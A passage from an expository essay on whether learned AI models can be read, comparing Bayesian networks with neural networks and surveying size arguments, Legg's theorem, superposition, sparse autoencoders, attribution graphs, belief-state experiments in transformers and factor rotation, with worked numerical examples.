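There is also a formal reason to doubt that the format matters much. As *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* points out, a neural network can be read as a Bayesian network if all its units use the logistic function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each unit then stands for a true-or-false variable H, and its rule is

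P(H = 1 | parents) = σ(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …)

where the g's are the values of the parents and the w's are the weights on the connections.

The two readings can still give different answers, because the neural network uses the expected value of each hidden variable as if it were the actual value. Suppose a hidden variable H is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the output is true with probability σ(4H). The Bayesian network averages the two cases, σ(4) = 0.982 and σ(0) = 0.5, and gets 0.741. The neural network replaces H with 0.5 and gets σ(2) = 0.881.

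The paper removes this mismatch by constructing a different probabilistic model, which replaces each hidden variable with L independent copies, each with 1/L of the original weight. In the example, two copies give a probability of 0.811, four give 0.844, and the result approaches 0.881 as L grows. The paper proves that in the limit every node agrees with the neural network, and that both models give the same gradients, which are used to adjust the weights during training. This construction requires an enormous number of variables, because each copy needs its own copies of everything that feeds into it. A node therefore needs L copies in the last hidden layer, L² in the layer before, and so on.

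This result shows that being a Bayesian network isn't enough to make a model readable. If it were, every neural network made of logistic units would be readable. But the result doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally hard to read in practice, because an algorithm that learns Bayesian networks might find more meaningful variables than the usual neural network training does.

The equivalence doesn't make neural networks readable either. The paper describes the infinite model as easy to understand because it is a tree and follows the layout of the original network. Its construction is easy to understand, but a reader who doesn't know what H stands for learns nothing from infinitely many copies of H. The paper's practical gains are in the accuracy of probabilities. On artificial data with known true probabilities, extra training based on ten copies reduced a network's average error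 from 0.034 to 0.024 in one setting, but increased it in several settings where the variables had stronger effects on each other. The exact proof also covers only logistic units, whereas most modern language models use other functions.

Researchers have long treated some models as both Bayesian models and neural networks. In *What Kind of Graphical Model Is the Brain?*, Hinton (2005) observed that if neurons count as latent variables, the human visual system is a graphical model with billions of variables and trillions of parameters. He also described an algorithm that turned a generic network with three hidden layers and 1.7 million connections into a good generative model of handwritten digits. Lake's model of handwritten characters covers nearly the same subject, but people chose its parts in advance, whereas nobody chose what the hidden variables in Hinton's network should stand for.

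### The argument from size

Lipton's flu example showed that a weight in a linear model can depend on which other features the model includes. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) adds that such effects are even harder to sort out with thousands or millions of features. According to the article, deep networks may be harder to understand than linear models when there are few features, but it is unclear whether this holds for large data sets with highly correlated features.

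Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Wentworth is right about something important but that his title goes too far. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes supposes that a neural network needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs M, with M much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in a literal sense, but basically nobody can understand either. The program is a thousand times smaller in both cases, so being much smaller than a neural network can do very little to make a program understandable.

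A commenter in the same discussion questions whether M would be much smaller. Modellers can manage with few parameters if they understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything useful. Otherwise, a flexible probabilistic program would need roughly as many parameters as a neural network. General knowledge of the world doesn't seem to fit either exception.

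Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, returns to the subject in response to a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, about the billions of inscrutable numbers in AI systems. Byrnes asks where a more readable system would store a fact such as "tyres are usually black". If programmers put it in the source code, they would also have to write that there are many types of tyre, that some aren't black, and that muddy ones don't look black. With enough such facts, the code would become too long to understand. If the system learned the fact from data, the learning algorithm might be short and clear, but the resulting model could still be hard to read. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, was also produced by a short, clear learning algorithm.

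Byrnes then asks whether it would help if those 175 billion numbers were the arrows in an unlabelled causal graph. A reader could look up any arrow and see how strongly one numbered node affects another, but wouldn't know what either node meant. He also doubts that a much smaller model could hold the same knowledge. The average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word to store all its information about the things those words describe.

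Researchers who study how to get an AI to report what it knows, a problem they call eliciting latent knowledge, have reached a similar conclusion. They sometimes imagine that an AI's knowledge takes the form of an explicit Bayesian network. Anyone could print this network after training, but the main reason not to bother is that it would probably be too big to make much sense of. Their remark, like Byrnes's question, is about a model that nobody has built. They actually have only a large neural network, and they use the Bayesian network to describe what might be happening inside it.

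People who want more readable AI would still need to read some of what a system has learned, even if they hoped only to know how it stores and uses its billion facts, as they would with a Bayesian network. For example, if the system's goal is to help people, that goal has to refer to whatever the system has learned about people, so someone would have to find that part and check it.

### Does the difficulty come from the subject matter?

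In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argues that large models are hard to understand because of what they learn about, and that this has little to do with their being made of matrices (the grids of numbers that hold a network's weights). Neural networks trained on images develop detectors for lines and curves, and then for eyes and faces. Text covers much more than images do, because people can write about things that exist, might exist or could not exist. A model that predicts text well has to represent much of this. 1a3orn considers it obvious that no other kind of model would be simpler inside if it predicted human text as well as GPT-4.

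1a3orn also thinks that matrices are easier to study than the known alternatives. Neurons in the brain fire at different times, which makes their interactions harder to follow. If engineers built a network out of physical artificial neurons, just reading the strengths of the connections might be a massive job. With matrices, researchers have an exact digital copy of every weight.

The claim about subject matter is plausible but untested, because nobody has built a probabilistic model of that ability to compare. It also leaves out how a model arranges what it has learned. Two models could contain the same facts while one keeps each concept in its own variable and the other spreads concepts over many shared units. Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so a reader has to separate the concepts before she can count them. The subject matter sets a minimum amount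 to understand, but a badly arranged model can take much more work.

Another objection, raised in the discussion under 1a3orn's post, is that if researchers fully understood a neural network, they could rewrite it as an ordinary program that behaves the same way, so people could try to write that readable program directly. The reply is that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, it seems possible to convert any network of ReLU units into a decision tree with exactly the same outputs, but the tree may be extremely large, and an algorithm that searched directly for decision trees might never find it.

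Chess gives the objectors some support. Programmers wrote rules by hand for judging chess positions, and these worked reasonably well, so people can sometimes write models that an automatic search for decision trees would not find. But chess has a small set of known rules, and even there trained neural networks eventually replaced the handwritten models.

### What Legg's theorem implies

Some people who think that unreadable AI was inevitable cite a theorem by Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. They take it to show that more capable systems must be more complicated, and that their learned parts will therefore be harder to interpret. The theorem concerns endless sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. The complexity K of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence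 so far and guesses the next symbol, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes for good. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and proves the following:

If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then K(p) > n − c,

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program that does what p does, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n.

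To prove this, Legg constructs a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong. A program runs the predictor at each step and outputs the opposite of its prediction. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on at least one simple sequence, so a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a high complexity must itself be complex.

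However, the theorem covers only the complexity of the predictor's program before it sees any data, so it leaves out what the predictor learns. Legg notes that one simple predictor can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed string forever. If that string is a million random bits, the predictor will eventually predict every bit correctly. By then it relies on a million bits of content learned from the data, but its program is no longer than it was at the start.

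Another of Legg's results makes the theorem even less relevant to ordinary learning. He describes a single predictor that can learn any sequence for which some program produces the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. The predictor tries all short programs, then longer ones. It would be far too slow to use, but its own program is short. So only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor. Text and medical records seem unlikely to require one.

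The argument still fails if the trained model, including all its weights, counts as the predictor. The model's learned content would then be part of the program that the theorem measures. But the theorem would apply only if the trained model could go on to learn every sequence up to some high complexity, including those that are practically impossible to compute, and nobody needs a language model to do that.

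Program length is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A list of a million telephone numbers has no short description, but anyone can use it. The Collatz procedure takes one line to state. It halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Yet mathematicians have not proved that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

Legg concludes that for any given formal system of mathematics, there is some complexity, probably on the order of 1,000, beyond which the system can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. This limits proofs of how general a predictor is, which is a separate question from what its variables stand for. The theorems also apply to all computable predictors, so they give no reason to prefer either Bayesian models or neural networks. Byrnes's simpler point about tyres and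 words is better evidence that a knowledgeable model must have a lot of learned content.

### Parts with a job that people can state

The strength of the argument from size depends on how people build a model as well as on how large it is. Engineers can give each part of the model a job they can describe, then test whether the part does that job. Or they can train the model end to end, adjusting all the parts together to improve the final output. Then no part has to do a separate job that a person would recognise.

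If engineers train the garden system end to end to predict wet grass, it may learn to overrule the sensor on the sprinkler's valve when other evidence suggests the sensor is broken. Its predictions improve, but the variable named "sprinkler" no longer means that the sensor detected an open valve, and it may be hard to tell when the system will overrule the reading. If an engineer instead writes a rule for broken sensors by hand, other people can read it, and she can include faults that have never occurred in the data.

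This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between Bayesian models and neural networks. Engineers can train small neural networks to do separate jobs, and an algorithm can fit all the tables of a Bayesian network together. Some systems combine the two. *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of Stan, a language for writing Bayesian models, mentions a Bayesian model in which a neural network replaced a numerically unstable estimate of galaxy mass. Such a model may be interpretable as a whole even though the neural network inside it remains a black box. The discussion also concedes that Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" if their authors don't try to make them clear, but says clarity is at least possible and generally expected.

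Wentworth's argument applies to ordinary software too. A programmer might create a variable called "price" for the amount a customer pays, and a colleague might later change the code so that the variable leaves out tax. Many real bugs arise this way, and it is partly why large programs are hard to understand. But the problem is much worse in a program generated by an algorithm than in one of the same size written by people. So two models of the same size can differ a great deal in how readable they are, which weakens the claim that only size matters.

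Both sides of the debate largely agree that a learned probabilistic model differs from a neural network only in degree, but they disagree about whether the difference is large enough to matter. Giving every part a human-defined job may let people build larger systems before they lose track of what the parts do, but it can also make the systems less capable, because end-to-end training is very effective. An enormous model would also be hard to understand even if every part were accurately explained. Suppose a Bayesian network had a billion nodes, each with an accurate paragraph about its meaning. At one minute per paragraph, one person would need about 1,900 years to read them all without a break, and would then still have to work out how the nodes affect one another.

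### Large simulators

Some people summarize the argument from size by saying that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Three useful programs are good counterexamples. The Unity game engine simulates a physical world, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates how diseases spread around the globe. A programmer who wants to change how RenderMan treats reflections can find the relevant part, read it, and test it separately, without understanding the rest of the program.

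The slogan is false even for some learned models, since Lake's programs for handwritten characters are both readable and useful. Byrnes prefers a narrower claim, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple for an AI with human-level general intelligence. The simulators don't refute this, because each covers a limited field and its programmers could draw on existing theories of mechanics, optics or epidemics when choosing its parts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a mathematician guesses which method will solve a problem, or how a speechwriter chooses a phrase.

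## The case that a trained neural network can be taken apart and read

Nobody programmed today's language models with a theory of how a speechwriter chooses a phrase, yet they choose phrases well, so their weights must contain some procedure for doing it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such procedures after training. They think people don't need to design a readable structure in advance, because training produces structure that researchers can recover. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath, writing on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, compare this work to biology, since nobody programmed the mechanisms of living organisms either.

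Proponents of this view agree with Wentworth that someone has to work out what each part stands for and check it. They dispute his claim that people are bad at this, and attribute much of the past failure to studying single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

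### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to record whether a text mentions a dog, whether it is in French, and whether it contains a recipe. The values of the two neurons define a point on a plane, and each feature can have its own direction there. The three directions are as far apart as possible when they are separated by 120 degrees.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
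|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer can read a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, neuron by neuron, adding the two products, and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Present in the text | Activation | Sums for dog, French, recipe | After removing negatives |
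|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only one feature present, it comes back perfectly. With two, each comes back at half strength, and with three, they cancel out. This is a good tradeoff if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, 99% of the texts with any of them have exactly one. If each is present in half of all texts, that share falls to 43%.

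Someone who studied neuron 1 alone would see it rise for dogs and fall for both French and recipes, and would struggle to name it. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition, when a layer has enough room for every feature but the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. They therefore define superposition as representing features in overlapping directions from which a later step can still recover each one.

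*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks and found that the networks arranged features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the same toy model packs more features into shared dimensions as the features become rarer. These experiments show that superposition can arise from ordinary training. The 2022 paper says it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

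The number of neurons needed to recover the features depends on the method. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a number of neurons that grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of an activation can work with a number of neurons that grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

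### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, nobody knows the directions or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder estimates them from a large sample of activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z₁ to z_M, usually by multiplying h by a grid of weights, adding a constant to each result and replacing negatives with zero. Its dictionary holds one direction dᵢ for each feature, and M is normally much larger than the number of neurons. Researchers train the encoder and the dictionary together to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

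‖h − (z₁d₁ + … + z_M d_M)‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_M|)

The reconstruction error on the left is the squared distance between the real activation and the one rebuilt from the features. The sparsity penalty on the right, called an L1 penalty, adds up the strengths, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without making the features any sparser.

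The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all rebuild the activation for "dog" exactly. Their penalties are λ, 4λ and 7λ, so the explanation with only a dog in it has the smallest penalty. For the text that mentions a dog in French, strengths of (1, 1, 0) rebuild the activation exactly, with a smaller penalty than any other exact solution. But the penalty also makes all strengths slightly too small. With λ = 0.1, the best strength for a dog alone is 0.95, and the best strengths for a dog in French are 0.9 each.

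Training doesn't name features, so someone has to name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most and describing what they have in common. That description may be wrong. Shi and colleagues also warn about evaluation scores, citing work in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points did nearly as well on several standard evaluations as fully trained ones.

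### The penalty as a prior

A sparse autoencoder is itself a latent-variable model. The feature strengths are unknown quantities that take new values with every input, and the activation is the observed data. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023) writes out the standard assumptions. Each strength has a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero that falls off exponentially on both sides:

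p(zᵢ) = (1/2s) exp(−|zᵢ|/s)

The scale s is the average size of a strength. If strengths can't be negative, an exponential distribution with the same scale replaces the Laplace. The model also assumes that the activation equals the weighted sum of directions plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance σ², which makes the likelihood proportional to

exp(−‖h − Σzᵢdᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the most probable strengths are those that minimise the negative logarithm of this product, which is, apart from a constant,

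‖h − Σzᵢdᵢ‖² / 2σ² + Σ|zᵢ| / s

Multiplying by 2σ² doesn't change which strengths are best, and it gives the autoencoder's formula with

λ = 2σ² / s

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and strengths average 0.8, then λ = 2 × 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.1, the value in the example above. Noisier activations justify a larger penalty because more of the apparent weak features are probably noise. In practice, researchers usually choose λ by trying several values, so the prior is explicit in the formula but doesn't represent anyone's beliefs about the features.

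A sparse autoencoder with a million features is a probabilistic model with a million unnamed latent variables that an algorithm learned from data. Critics of Bayesian models say people couldn't read such a model, but interpretability researchers use one to read neural networks. If its features turn out to be readable, that is evidence in favour of large latent-variable models too. But the autoencoder's graph is unusually simple. Every arrow runs from a feature to the neurons, and the prior treats the features as independent, so no arrow connects one feature to another the way an arrow connects clouds to rain.

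The prior can also be criticized, as supporters of explicit assumptions would want. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) objects that a Laplace prior expresses sparsity only weakly. A feature strength drawn from it is almost never exactly zero, whereas most features should be completely absent from most inputs. A prior with a spike at zero would fit better, but it would make the absence of every feature the most probable answer, whatever the data. The paper therefore draws samples from the whole posterior. Ordinary sparse autoencoders return one set of strengths with no measure of uncertainty.

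Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found another questionable assumption. The penalty is added up separately for each token (a word or piece of a word), which amounts to assuming that a token's features are independent of its neighbours' features. In the language models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, made the same objection for images. Shuffling all the patches of a picture would not change the autoencoder's score, so nothing discourages it from splitting a lawn among several features. The team changed the prior so that neighbouring patches tend to share features. On artificial data with known features, recovery improved in 288 of 300 settings. On a real vision model, the features matched objects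 and regions better, but the rebuilt activations were less accurate.

### From sparse coding to current practice

The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the formula in 1996 and 1997 under the name sparse coding, long before it was used on language models. Lubana and colleagues take their Bayesian reading of autoencoders from the 1997 paper. For each new input, sparse coding searches for the strengths that minimise the formula, rather than computing them with an encoder.

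Searching separately for every activation is slow, so autoencoders use a trained encoder that computes all the strengths in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as giving up some precision to save computation. In the triangle, no choice of weights for a one-layer encoder gives the exact strengths both for every feature alone and for every pair. To compute the strength of "dog", the encoder would have to account for how much of the activation "French" explains, but a single layer computes each strength without using the others. Sparse coding does account for this, which is a form of explaining away.

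Many current autoencoders also drop the L1 penalty. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists TopK as a popular alternative, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU keeps a strength only if it exceeds a learned threshold. These methods avoid the shrinkage the L1 penalty causes. They can still be described as priors, but less naturally. TopK, for example, corresponds to assuming that at most k features occur together and that all combinations of k or fewer are equally plausible, whatever their strengths.

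### How researchers build an attribution graph

A dictionary can show which features are active but not how they lead to an output. *Circuit Tracing*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, presents a method for tracing how they do and applies it to an 18-layer language model. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's list separately.

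Researchers build the graph for one prompt as follows.

1. They train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes the input of an MLP and has to reproduce its output. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLPs. The result is the replacement model, whose parts are sparse features instead of neurons.
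3. They run the prompt through the original model and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. With these errors added back, the replacement model gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
4. They freeze the attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values for this prompt. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
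5. They draw an arrow for each contribution, remove the weak ones, and name and group the features that remain.

Suppose the prompt is "The sprinkler ran all night, so the grass is", and the model's next word is "wet". A feature for wetness might receive 1.2 from a sprinkler feature, 0.3 from a grass feature and −0.1 from an error node, for a total of 1.4. The graph then implies that removing the sprinkler feature would lower the total to 0.2 and make "wet" less likely. Researchers test this by setting the sprinkler feature to zero in the original network and rerunning it. If "wet" stays just as likely, the graph leaves something out, perhaps a change in attention, which the graph holds fixed, or another feature that compensates for the loss of the sprinkler feature.

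Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies to the replacement model, because it is a second model that imitates the first. The interventions partly answer her objection, since they test the original network and can show that an explanation is wrong. The error nodes show where the imitation fails, but nobody can read what they contain, so if a large part of an output passes through them, most of the explanation is missing.

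An attribution graph looks like a Bayesian network, but each of its arrows records one contribution on one prompt, whereas an arrow in the sprinkler network comes with probabilities that hold on every day. The graph is therefore a local explanation, and a different prompt needs a new one. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used a related method to study three known mechanisms in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, including the one for matching brackets. Groups from several companies and non-profit laboratories have since repeated and extended the attribution-graph work, and the open-source program *circuit-tracer* lets anyone build such graphs and change the features in them.

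### Do networks compute posteriors?

Some researchers begin with a probabilistic theory of what a network should contain and then look for it. They train networks on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An observer who sees only the symbols can keep a posterior over the hidden states, called a belief state. After a new symbol x, the probability of being in state j is

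b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where b(i) is the previous probability of state i, P(x, j | i) is the probability of emitting x and moving from i to j, and P(x) is the total probability of the symbol under the previous belief.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point would hold the following beliefs about what comes next.

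| Digits seen | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random digit | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Whether an observer has seen 1, 0 or 0, 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if she has seen 0, 1, she knows exactly where she is in the cycle and can predict the two digits after the next one with certainty. A belief state therefore contains more than a prediction of the next symbol.

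Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. They trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 numbers in its residual stream. The regression reproduced the fractal. It still worked on the other 80% of the data when they fitted it to only 20%, but when they randomly reassigned beliefs to inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

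In another process, many of the 36 possible belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). So the network had learned more about the hidden process than it needed to predict the next symbol. However, Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network used the directions they had found.

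Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the same Mess3 network. Ordinary regression again recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, but when they changed the activations along the regression's directions, the network's output hardly moved. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If the directions in the data are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

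where n is the number of examples and λ is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose an important direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2, while a nearly constant direction has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.48 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, over 90% of the regression's squared weight lay on a single direction in which the activations hardly varied at all.

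Emneby and colleagues then tried a range of values for λ and kept the one whose directions had effects on the output closest to those the theory predicts. The squared error in decoding the beliefs was about 40 times larger with this regression, but interventions based on it mostly worked. The error after an intervention fell from 0.214 to 0.002, nearly as low as for a method trained directly on the results of interventions. The network therefore does use something close to the belief state, as originally concluded, but the regression that decoded the beliefs most accurately was poor evidence for it.

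### Comparisons with exact posteriors

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compared the outputs of small transformers with exactly calculated Bayesian posteriors. In one task, a secret code paired each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs, and the transformer saw the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, so the correct posterior gives each a probability of 1/8, an uncertainty of 3 bits. The transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the transformer couldn't have memorised them.

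Agarwal and colleagues also gave transformers a new hidden Markov model in every sequence. The average error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits over 50 steps. A plain feedforward network of the same size had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths. When they renumbered the hidden states, the transformer's accuracy didn't change, so its calculations, like the sprinkler network's, don't depend on the labels.

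The precision is less robust than the best figure suggests. Another transformer of about the same size, tested in a comparison of network types, had an error of 0.049 bits over the training length. In the same comparison, Mamba, a type of network without attention, had an error of 0.024 bits. These results also measure only the predictions, and a correct prediction doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The training objective alone gives a reason to expect good posteriors, because the Bayesian predictions are exactly the ones that minimise the average error in this kind of training.

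Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer does the calculation. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but attention processes all earlier symbols in parallel. They found that attention starts from the prior over hidden states and adds a separate correction for each symbol. For one version of Mess3, a symbol's weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step into the past. The sum ignores how pieces of evidence combine, so it isn't the correct posterior, but the MLP that follows brings it close to the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the attention pattern and several of the network's internal vectors from the equations. Predicting them this way comes closer to reading a network than fitting a regression does, although the network was tiny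 and the researchers knew in advance which process had produced its data.

Networks can also learn to divide a problem into parts without being told what the parts are. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), transformers were trained only on symbols that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. A joint belief about all five processes can vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The trained networks used about 10, with a separate set of directions for each process.

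Separate beliefs lose information when an observation links the causes. In the sprinkler network, if the grass is wet, the probability that the sprinkler was on is 0.430 and the probability that it rained is 0.708. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.304 that both happened, but the correct figure is 0.138. When the researchers linked the five processes in a similar way, the networks still learned separate beliefs early in training and only gradually added the missing dimensions. This tendency should make networks easier to read, but less accurate until they add those dimensions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to pairs of agents that respond to each other, and reports that transformers represent each agent's belief separately and rely on these representations.

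All these networks were small and had seen only artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested six open language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, without further training. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Regression recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 on letters it hadn't been fitted to. When the researchers replaced the belief in the model's later layers with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief instead didn't produce those predictions.

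Balcells and colleagues also used ordinary regression to decode the beliefs, so their decoding is open to the same criticism as the Mess3 experiment. But for the interventions they fitted a regression from beliefs to activations, which doesn't favour nearly constant directions. Other limits matter more. They chose processes that the models could predict well, and even then the models were typically only about as accurate as a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters. They also couldn't rule out that the interventions worked by changing the part of the belief that determines the next letter. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) also found that networks pretrained on such processes represent beliefs linearly.

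These experiments are good evidence that training can produce something close to Bayesian inference without anyone designing it. But in each experiment, the researchers knew the hidden states and could calculate which posterior to look for. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text, so anyone who wants to interpret an ordinary language model still has to discover what its variables are.

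### Where the three views disagree

People who favour probabilistic structure, people who think size defeats both kinds of model, and interpretability researchers disagree on five points.

1. What ties a learned variable to the thing it seems to stand for. Supporters of probabilistic models rely on priors and on restrictions that people have chosen. Interpretability researchers rely on interventions, which can show what a variable does inside a model but not whether it tracks trees or only green pixels. Wentworth thinks a node in a Bayesian network needs just as much checking as a neuron.
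2. Whether probabilistic models stay readable part by part as they grow. If large ones built for real use kept tables or topics that people could understand, the argument from size would be weaker.
3. How much of a network the recovered features explain. A graph may account for one answer and still leave out most of what the network can do, and error nodes may hide the parts that matter.
4. Whether anyone can use an explanation with millions of correct parts. Byrnes doubts it. Others expect that most questions will involve only a few parts, or that machines will do much of the reading.
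5. Whether readability costs ability. People who want to design structure in, whether through probabilistic programs or through networks trained to be sparse, have to show that their models can compete. Those who take networks apart after training leave the network's abilities as they are, but they have to work with whatever structure training produced.

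## Does a learned variable mean what its name or its prior says?

The form of a prior affects how reliably a learned variable represents what it seems to stand for. The prior that modellers use most often does very little to ensure this.

### Rotating the factors

A factor model explains a list of measurements x by a shorter list of latent factors z:

x = Wz + noise

Each entry of W, called a loading, is the strength of one factor's effect on one measurement. The standard prior makes the factors independent and gives each one a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

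Suppose a researcher fits two factors to a school's scores on four tests. One factor raises scores in reading and vocabulary, and the other raises scores in algebra and geometry, so she names them verbal and mathematical ability. A colleague fits the same data with the factors (verbal + mathematical)/√2, which he names general ability, and (verbal − mathematical)/√2, which he names a leaning towards words.

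| Test | Her loadings: verbal, mathematical | His loadings: general, leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Vocabulary | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Algebra | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Geometry | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |

Take a student whose verbal ability is 2 and whose mathematical ability is 1. In the colleague's model her general ability is 2.12 and her leaning is 0.71. Both models predict a reading score of 2 and an algebra score of 1. They agree for every other student too, because for any rotation R,

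(WRᵀ)(Rz) = Wz

The factors also have the same prior density in both models, because a standard Gaussian density depends only on the sum of the squared factors, which is 5 in each. So no amount of data can show which researcher is right, even though both wrote down an explicit prior and chose sensible names.

A different prior can remove this freedom. Suppose each ability has a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|z|). A student with verbal ability 2 and average mathematical ability sits at (2, 0) on the first researcher's axes and at (1.41, 1.41) on her colleague's. The absolute values add up to 2 on the first axes and 2.83 on the second, so the prior density is 2.3 times higher on the first. One student can't settle which axes are right, because a student equally good at both subjects would favour the colleague's. But if the abilities follow independent Laplace distributions,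 students near an axis are more common than students equally far from the origin but between the axes, so a researcher can find the axes from a large sample.

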